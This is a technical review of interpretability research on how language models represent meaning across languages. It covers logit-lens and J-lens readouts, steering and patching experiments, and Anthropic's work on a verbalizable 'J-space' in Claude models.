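Translation is a harder test than paraphrase, since an English sentence and its Chinese translation have almost no tokens in common. Wu and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 5,260 such pairs in four models: Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix. They subtracted the average similarity of non-matching sentences from each pair's score, because even random pairs can have similar vectors. Translations still had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) finds the same pattern in other models and language pairs.

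Wu and colleagues compared arithmetic expressions written in digits with expressions written in English words. Exact translations such as "5+3" and "five plus three" were the most alike, possibly just because "5" and "five" have similar embeddings. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, which suggests that the vector contains the result of the sum. Some of this similarity may instead come from the numbers' rough size, because the second number always had one digit, so the first numbers in two additions with the same total differed by at most eight.

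A test with logical notation rules out shared words as an explanation. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation marks Eleanor as the agent and Evelyn as the recipient. Wu and colleagues took 2,233 sentences of this kind and swapped the two names in the notation to make a false description with the same words. The sentence's vector was closer to the true description than to the false one, though in BLOOM the difference was close to chance. So the shared content includes who did what, as well as which people and things the sentence mentions.

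That content can also look like a set of labels. Just before Llama 3 reaches a name in one of these sentences, its later middle layers give an unusually high logit lens score to the word for that name's role, such as "recipient". The raw score is nearly always highest for "agent", so the pattern appears only after subtracting each role's average score. Llama 2 doesn't show the pattern, but in Llama 3 a middle layer that matches sentences by meaning also contains a category that linguists use.

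The same study extends the comparison to code, images and sound. At the commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers favour the English word "and" over the token that comes next. In two vision-language models, images are closer to their own captions than to other captions, and the same holds for sound clips and their labels in an audio model. When one of the vision-language models was shown plain patches of colour, the word nearest to its vectors was the colour's name up to about 20% of the time. That is far above chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but the nearest word was usually something else.

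Images also contain information that no caption would give. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) searched for statistically independent directions in three vision-language models' vectors for pieces of an image, without first converting the vectors into words. Some directions respond to an object, such as a zebra, and others to a position, such as the upper left, whatever the image shows there. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the share of directions tied to position rises in the deeper layers. A picture and its caption can therefore share some content without having the same vector, and a logit lens would miss much of the difference.

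### Steering Spanish with English words

Similarity might be a side effect of training, and the model might never use it. To test this, Wu and colleagues took the difference between a model's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer and added it to the stream at the same layer while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the continuation, usually with little loss of fluency. In Spanish, the English words worked about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo".

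Sentiment is a broad property, so a vector that makes positive words more likely might do so in any language. The arithmetic intervention is more specific. Given "4=1+", a model should write "3". The researchers added the difference between the vectors for two English number words to make the model write "2" instead. At the best strength, the models wrote "2" and then "+1" to correct the sum in over 90% of 846 cases.

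Wu and colleagues interpret the correction as a change in the model's reasoning. However, once a model has written "4=1+2", that text is part of its input, and the model can use it to continue with "+1". The experiment shows that an English number word can change a digit, but it provides little evidence about a shared space in the middle layers, because the intervention was close to the output, at layer 25 of Llama 3 and layer 30 of Llama 2, which each have 32 layers.

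In another intervention, the researchers added the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" at layer 17 while Llama 2 was writing a call to Python's "range" function. The function accepts either an end point alone or both a start and an end. In up to 67% of 159 cases, the model switched from giving only an end point to giving both. An English word that describes an argument's role can therefore affect code in which the word never appears.

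### Changing the language without changing the concept

If a vector holds meaning and language in separate parts, it should be possible to replace one and keep the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). One prompt gave five examples of words translated from German to Italian, then a German word to translate, such as the word for "book". A second prompt did the same from French to Chinese and ended with the French word for "lemon". The researchers took the vector at the last position of the first prompt after a given layer and used it to replace the vector at the same layer and position in the second.

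| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

These are averages over 200 pairs of prompts. In the middle row, the patch changes the language of the answer but not the concept. The last position seems to hold the output language by about layer 12, and the concept only reaches it from about layer 16. Dumas and colleagues note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

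To change only the concept, the researchers instead patched the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced that token's vector at a chosen layer and every later layer. When they started at any layer up to 15, Llama answered "book" in Chinese.

Two mechanisms could produce these results. The model might extract a concept that doesn't depend on the input language and then express it in the output language. Or it might keep "the German word for book" as a unit and translate it with machinery specific to that pair of languages. Under the first hypothesis, the vector for a word in language ℓ is roughly

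z = z_concept + z_ℓ

Averaging the vectors for the same concept in k languages then gives

z_concept + (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k)/k

so the concept keeps its full strength while the language parts are mixed together. Under the second hypothesis, Dumas and colleagues expected the average to be an unusable mixture.

When the researchers averaged over words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the model became more likely to give the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. They also found the benefit in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages.

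This supports a shared concept, but part of the improvement could come from copying, because a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word and the answer was supposed to be in Chinese. Separate translators for each language might also handle the mixture if they all contributed weakly to the same answer.

A second experiment avoids the copying problem. The researchers averaged a concept's vectors from Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean, and put the result into a prompt for an English definition. Llama's definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the English word. The model can therefore use the averaged vector to write a description as well as to choose a single word.

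This is good evidence for the weaker version of the abstract-space picture, in which the stream is a sum of g(meaning) and r(form). But Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts that have a word in every language they used, not concepts such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### A plural that isn't English

A grammatical label such as "plural" could itself be abstract, with one feature shared by English, Turkish and Hebrew even though they form plurals differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such shared features in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes to detect grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense. They then found the 32 SAE features with the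 most influence on each probe.

Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average performance to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

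These removals affected the probes, which the model doesn't use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed a single feature while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present tense into a past one or a singular into a plural, and it rarely changed the other categories. But some categories were hard to change through one feature. The researchers often had to raise a feature far above its normal strength, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe also had little effect on the translation.

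The SAEs may also exaggerate the overlap. The researchers trained them mostly on English text, so the SAEs may have few features specific to Turkish and reconstruct Turkish vectors from features learned on English. The researchers checked that the SAEs could reconstruct vectors from other languages well, but that doesn't show that Llama itself uses the same features for English and Turkish.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used a method that doesn't depend on an SAE. Languages express negation very differently. English has "not", French puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before it. For each of four languages, the researchers wrote 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They averaged the difference between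 the two vectors at one layer and position:

d = average(h_negative − h_positive)

They then added a multiple of d to the stream at every token of a new sentence to negate it as the model translated it, or subtracted the multiple to remove a negation. They counted an attempt as a success only if the translation reversed the negation, stayed in the requested language and kept the rest of the content.

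Directions from one language worked well in the others. Averaged over all such transfers, success rates in the six models ranged from 80% to 95%, both for adding a negation and for removing one. Random directions typically succeeded 0% of the time. Transfer was weaker for some pairs. For example, the French direction added negation to Vietnamese sentences only 45% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. English directions also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the researchers had not used to find them.

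The directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, so they are clearly related but not identical. Some of the difference may be because the researchers used different sentences for each language.

The direction also covers negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence with an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

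This very nearly fits the label picture, because adding one vector for "negated" to sentences with different words changes the output in the way the vector's name implies. It also fits the abstract-space picture, since the vector works across languages. The two pictures are compatible here because the label itself is abstract.

In each of three models, Nguyen and colleagues also found a single SAE feature with similar effects. The feature in Gemma 3 4B responds mostly to negation words, as early as layer 4. The one in Llama 3.1 8B responds to other words in negated sentences. A feature that works in many languages can therefore still be tied to particular words, for example by detecting any word that means "not".

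Negation may also be an unusually favourable case. Nguyen and colleagues tested only translation, and they used two to six times the average difference between negative and positive sentences. They also cite another 2026 study, by some of the same researchers, in which most SAE features active in several languages did not have the same effect in each. Brinkmann and colleagues had found that languages shared few features for negation, though they looked only at the features that mattered to their probes.

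### Is the shared space English?

In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 while it did simple tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word. In the middle layers, the English word was more probable than the word in the requested language, which became more probable only near the end. Many people concluded that language models "think in English".

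Wu and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary text. When Llama 3 processed Chinese Wikipedia articles, its vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, Chinese dominated the middle layers even when the text was English. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Which language acts as the pivot, if any, evidently depends on the training data.

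The logit lens can also produce English words from a vector with nothing English in it, because it can only output tokens. Suppose a middle-layer vector holds only the concept of a book, and its dot product is 10 with the output vector for "book" but 8 with that for the French "livre". The softmax function then makes "book" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "livre". The difference could arise because "book" appeared far more often in training and the model learned a better output vector for it. The logit lens measures how well each word's output vector fits the concept, so an English result doesn't show that the model has translated the text into English.

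In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested whether a shared space needs English. They trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

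They then analyzed each model with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, this is a second network with a large dictionary of features. But where an SAE reconstructs a vector, a transcoder predicts what the MLP blocks will add to the stream, and a feature at one layer can contribute to the predictions for all later ones. For each feature, the researchers counted how often it was active in each language. If p_l is language l's share of that activity, the feature's multilingual score is

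H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l / log 5

A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, a feature active in only one scores 0, and a feature split evenly between two scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output. The curve has the same shape for every mixture, and the model without English peaks at layers 5 and 6. English therefore isn't necessary for the middle layers to share features between languages.

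When English is common in the training text, the shared features still become more like those for English. In the models trained with English, the features for other languages overlapped with those for English by 77% to 84%, and the overlap grew with the share of English in the training text. The other languages overlapped with one another by 89%, so these figures don't suggest that they are connected only through English.

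Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. That claim goes further than the evidence, since the same architecture with only four layers showed no rise and fall. They trained the smaller models on different text, though, so depth may not be the only reason. The shared space may also depend on the data, because people write about similar things in all these languages and it is more efficient for a model to learn about them once. A 12-layer model with 178 million parameters is also very small by current standards, but the same curve appeared in Llama 3.2 1B.

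### Two ways to ask for the language, two answers

If a model did work through a particular language, different methods should agree on which one. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, September 2026) compared two kinds of method on the same vectors, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first kind decodes words from a vector, using the logit lens or a version of it with a learned adjustment, then identifies their language. The second fits a cluster to each language's vectors at every layer and finds the cluster that a new vector most resembles.

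The logit lens gave English words a relatively high probability in Llama 2 even when the translation prompts contained no English. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 8B and weakest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. This fits the earlier finding that an English pivot depends on the training data.

On exam questions in ten languages, between half and three quarters of the way through the network, the plain logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the clusters gave more weight to the language of the question. The gap between the two methods was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. The learned adjustment also moved the readings away from English, perhaps only because it is trained to match the last layer, where the model is about to write in the language of the question.

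The clustering results also differed between models. In Llama 2 and Aya, the languages became hard to tell apart soon after the first layers and separated again later. In OLMo 2, they stayed separate in nearly every layer, even though the words read from its vectors were often English. Bayazit and colleagues also compared the methods throughout the training of OLMo 2 and Apertus, and agreement stayed low. They conclude that the methods measure different things and that there is no known correct answer to judge them against.

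The disagreement makes sense if a vector has several parts. The clusters may mostly reflect r(form), while the logit lens detects whatever makes certain tokens likelier. Neither method isolates the concept. Separate clusters also don't rule out shared meaning, as the toy model of "bank" and "banque" showed.

### A second language moves English concepts

The layout of a shared space could still depend on the languages a model has learned. In *Double Trouble* (August 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and the others also learned one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

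Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so their vectors can't be compared directly. For each pair of models, the researchers found the rotation that best matched the vectors for 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red and white. If u is the direction from one end of a contrast to the other, u · x gives the position of concept x. The disagreement between models a and b is

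D = average of |u_a · x_a − u_b · x_b|

over all the concepts. "Wedding dress", for example, might lie closer to red in one model and closer to white in another.

Two English-only models also differ if training starts from different random weights. The researchers subtracted this difference, so a positive result means the second language made the models differ more. They compared the models in four ways for each of the eight languages, for a total of 32 comparisons.

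| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total amount of training | Different | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was positive in all 32 comparisons, though some of the estimates for individual languages were very uncertain. The first two rows are the most informative, because in the last two the English-only model was trained on twice as much English as the bilingual one. The effect is smaller in the first two rows but still present.

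The extra disagreement was also largest, on average, in the middle layers, where representations should be most neutral if the abstract-space picture is right. In comparisons where the models shared English documents, it averaged 0.386 for vectors in context and only 0.014 for token embeddings. This gap might arise because longer vectors can have larger dot products, but the peak in the middle layers remained when the researchers scaled every vector to the same length.

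However, when they compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the extra disagreement was smaller in context (0.015) than in the token embeddings (0.029). A second language may therefore shift concepts along broad contrasts without greatly changing which concepts are close together.

If the two languages had completely separate spaces, learning Persian would be less likely to move English concepts. The result is thus compatible with a shared space, though not a neutral one. But the concepts could also move because the two languages compete for the same limited set of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of language and training condition, and they didn't test whether the changes affect what a model writes.

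### What stays specific to a language

The first layers process the tokens of a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models split Arabic words into small fragments, even though the vocabulary came from equal amounts of text in each language. The layers up to the third then had to put the words back together. A few words with the same meaning were already linked across languages at the first layer, but only where each word was a single token.

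Near the output, the models must produce words in one language. A small set of transcoder features in the last layers are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their own language. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and switched on those for another, words in the new language moved up the ranking of possible next tokens. Getting the exact word usually took further changes. In the models where English dominated, it had fewer such features than the other languages, as if English were the default and the others required an explicit signal.

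The middle layers still carry language-specific information, as Martins and Dunn showed with classifiers in Llama 3.2 1B. *LangFIR* (2026) cites evidence that language-specific structure is strongest in the later layers, where related languages also have similar directions.

Some grammar also stays tied to one language in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues found that the features for predicting determiners, such as "the" or the French "le", were mostly language-specific, while languages shared more of the middle-layer features for words with more content. A model can use one "feminine" feature for both French and German, but it still has to learn separately that the word for "moon" is feminine in French and masculine in German.

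## Which of its contents can a model report and reason with?

A middle layer can hold concepts that many languages share alongside information that belongs to only one. These kinds of content may also do different jobs. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They report that a small part of the residual stream holds concepts that a model can name and reason with, while a much larger part holds, among other things, most of its grammatical information. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. ("Global workspace" is a term from neuroscience, but the experiments make sense without the theory behind it.)

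### From a small change to a list of words

To find this part, the researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the stream at position t after layer l. The final vector at position t′ then changes by approximately

(∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit change in the j-th number of the middle-layer vector. At position t, the matrix is the identity plus the response of the later layers, because the stream carries δ forward. Attention is the only way δ can affect later positions.

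In a single text, this matrix mixes what a vector generally disposes the model to say with the use that one text makes of it. In a question about an animal's legs, for example, a small push towards "spider" may make "8" more likely, but in most texts it would not. The researchers therefore averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

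To read a middle-layer vector, they replace all the remaining layers with J_l and then apply the model's usual output step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the logit lens. To see the difference, suppose the stream has only two entries. A middle layer stores "spider" in the first entry, later layers add 0.8 times the first entry to the second, and the output step reads "spider" from the second. For h = (5, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, while the J-lens accounts for the copying and gives it 0.8 × 5 = 4 (leaving out normalization).

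The J-lens predicts the next token less accurately than the logit lens or the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction. But it is better at finding concepts that the model needs to reach an answer and never writes. On one question with an unstated intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 of 100 onwards. On questions of this type, deleting the J-lens direction for an unstated concept changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses.

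Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, suggests that the tuned lens skips ahead because its learned map picks up whatever tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model hasn't reached yet. The tiny changes the J-lens relies on, he suggests, are too small to set off such further processing. Nanda also notes that versions of the J-lens that count only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests, so most of the gain comes from counting later words. For example, in "Michael Jordan plays", "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan", but the model may well need it soon.

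### A few word vectors and a large remainder

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W_U J_l. The researchers use these vectors to split the stream into two parts:

h_l = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k + remainder

Here v_1 to v_k are the J-lens vectors of k tokens, the weights c_i are never negative, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. For any other vector, an algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses tokens and weights that approximate it well, and this approximation is the vector's J-space component. The same procedure works on a direction that doesn't come from any particular text, as in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026).

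Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, which would contain the sum of any two of its vectors. Adding two J-space vectors that each use 25 tokens can give one that needs 50. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so with no limit on k, the J-lens vectors could produce practically any stream vector. The name misled several readers who discussed *a global workspace in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One argued that the researchers had found a good way to identify meaningful directions, not a separate channel for a model's thoughts.

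The first k terms are a few fixed vectors with weights, as in the label picture. But these labels are words, and they need not describe the token at that position. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". After a few more animals, it contained nearly all 80 words on the list, most of which the model hadn't reached. When the list changed to colours, one colour displaced most of the animals. With lists of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

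The readout in these tests seems to represent a topic through the words that belong to it. The researchers estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but the number of separate ideas is probably much smaller. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions would explain, so far more of the variance lies outside it.

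### Where in the network does the readout make sense?

Up to about 38% of the network's depth, the J-lens mostly returns noise. From there to about 92%, it shows concepts that often appear in neither the text nor the next word. In the last few layers, it shows the next token.

Several measurements change at about the same depths. Around layer 38, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the same token begins to top the readout across several positions, as we'd expect of content about a passage. Near layer 92, this persistence falls, and the lens becomes much better at predicting the next token. The band starts later than the middle stages that other methods find, many of which begin around a fifth of the way through the network. It may also be less distinct in other models. When Nanda and two students built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, the middle layers looked more like two or three overlapping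 bands.

All of these measurements use the J-lens, so they can't tell us whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. One further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and, in place of a country's token embedding, put in a mixture of two:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the vector had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

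s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

In the early layers, s rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38 on, s stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. When the mixture was as ambiguous as possible, the vectors for individual sentences mostly fell near one country or the other.

This counts against the idea that the token embedding remains a large part of the sum. The embedding's contribution changes in proportion to α at every depth, so the whole vector can switch abruptly only if what the layers have added far outweighs the embedding along this line. But real text never contains a token that is half France and half China, and the model may handle ordinary ambiguity differently. The switch also became sharper over roughly layers 21 to 42, so layer 38 is near the end of a gradual change. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had suggested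 an experiment of this kind in response to an early draft. They accept that the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation, but they think it is unclear how closely its limits resemble those of human attention.

### Using an adjective without naming it

A model can use a grammatical property without having the property's name in its J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, these tokens appeared at three positions. In both cases the question came before the passage, so Claude could take it into account while reading. The researchers found the same pattern for tense, grammatical number, dialect, register and tone.

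The model must have had the grammatical information both times, since it chose a suitable word. The question changed whether the J-space contained a name for that information. This is a single example for each property, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. It used 24 texts for each of four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalization. For each property, the researchers built a probe from the average difference between texts with and without it, then removed the probe's J-space component.

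They then asked the model to imagine, for example, that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. Such instructions typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by about one at most. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

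Claude seems to represent "past tense" in two ways. One follows the grammar of the text and behaves like the labels in Lee and Trott's example. The other is closer to the concept that the word "past" expresses, and an instruction can activate it even when the text is in the present tense. The label picture describes the first quite well, and the abstract-space picture describes the second. Having two representations may also explain why researchers who use different methods disagree about what the middle layers contain, since a grammar probe and a lens that reads out words could each detect only one of them.

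Sparse autoencoder features show a similar division. The researchers applied the J-lens to each feature's direction and measured how concentrated the scores were on a few tokens. Features with concentrated scores included one for limits and numerical ranges, whose top tokens mean "limit" in more than one language. Features with diffuse scores were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in code that counts down, or the first digit of a page range in a citation. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed the threshold for concentrated scores in any layer. This figure is only a rough guide because a feature can mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

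### A Spanish text by Victor Hugo

If the two kinds of content do different jobs, changing one should affect some tasks and leave others alone. To test this, the researchers used the patch that exchanges the amounts of two directions in a vector. Let V be a matrix with the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" as its columns. They find the amounts c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, exchange the two numbers to get c′, and replace h with

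h + V(c′ − c)

They applied this to questions about a passage in Spanish.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
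| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout during all of these tasks, but only the first four depended on it. In terms of the sum g(meaning) + r(form), a vector can hold the concept of Spanish as part of its meaning and separately hold whatever makes the model write Spanish. However, the researchers changed only the vectors at the question's tokens, so the model could still use attention to get the language from the passage and continue in Spanish.

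Character counts are in the J-space only when the task calls for them. A test of this builds on *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which described the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, stated the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number.

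While the model was continuing the passage, the readout contained no numbers, and changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the number, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. With the same change, it answered "65". When asked for the number's first letter, it answered "F" before the change and "S" after it, although it never wrote a number. Results for 11 passages were similar. The researchers conclude that the model can use a count for line breaks without the J-space, and brings the count into the J-space when another operation needs it.

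### Spiders, ants and arithmetic

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens readout in the middle layers, though neither the question nor the answer contains it. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-hop questions, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

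Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers themselves, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" could instead change the answer directly, if the J-lens vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the one for "ant" a little of "6". In that case, both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

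The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the stream. They first built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. The probe for China, for example, was the average vector over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, minus the average for all the concepts. The J-space component made up only about 10% to 15% of such a probe's variance. They then swapped different parts of the probes in 90 questions.

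| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder of the probes, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

A small part of the representation therefore accounts for most of the effect on the model's answer. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that later layers can use the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space when the coordinates there aren't held fixed. However, holding them fixed also keeps the original concept active. An intact "China" in the J-space may then compete with "France" in the remainder, making the original answer more likely.

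The researchers got similar results when they asked Claude to think of an item from a category and name it. The J-space component carried only 6% to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance. Swapping this component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They rescaled both changes to the same size, so the result shows that a change in the J-space component has much more effect than an equally large change in the remainder. It doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

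When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of its readout in that order. Changing a number with a direction found without the J-lens works at about the depth where the J-lens first ranks that number highly. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The model evidently carries out the remaining steps on the replacement number. But changing 4 or 17 in the J-space had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

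The model can also use one concept in the J-space for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries, but in only 76 of 192 across countries, months, animals and number words. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that total to 101. No number-word swap worked at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the J-lens vectors for the words.

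One example bears on whether different languages share a space. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answers with the Chinese word for "big". Its middle layers show the English words "big" and "bigger", the Chinese answer, and the word "Chinese". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". We'd expect this if the model represents a concept separately from the output language.

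It is weaker evidence that the concept is English. Nanda suspects that the English and Chinese words have similar vectors, so changing one would also change the other. He adds that English words could rank higher just because their output vectors are longer. His group replicated the multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but its other results were mixed. For two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the group's questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says could be because his group made mistakes or because the model is weaker. He still considers the paper's main claim, that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, well supported.

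### Is the J-space just a queue of words to say?

A commenter on *a global workspace in language models* argues that, given how the J-lens is defined, we should expect it to find a buffer of words the model may soon write. The commenter sees signs of both such a buffer and something more abstract.

One of the paper's experiments helps to separate the two. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept. One implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and they asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" at layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both cases, as we'd expect if the model was preparing to say it. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.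 At those earlier layers, the vector was helping the model avoid the word, so it can't have been only a step towards saying it.

The researchers also tested the model without most of its J-space. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

| Little or no loss | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact |
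|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Answering two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Answering trivia questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Judging sentiment | Summarizing |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The grammar result fits the other experiments. Models also did much better on school maths problems when they could write out the steps, presumably because the text then stored results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

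It is less clear what the tasks in the second column have in common. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet trivia questions were among the tasks where performance fell most. All the tasks in the first column let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of those in the second require it to produce its own words. The method leaves likely next tokens in place but can remove words that the model would write a little later, so this may explain some of the drop in performance on translation and sonnets. The researchers call the tasks the model can still do "automatic", but acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

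### What a lens made of words can miss

Because the J-lens has one vector per token, it has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. When a question required Claude to infer "photosynthesis", the J-lens could show only "phot". The researchers tried to get around this by averaging the model's vectors at the end of passages that lead up to a chosen word without containing it, then correcting for what the vectors for all words have in common. Using these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this version sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

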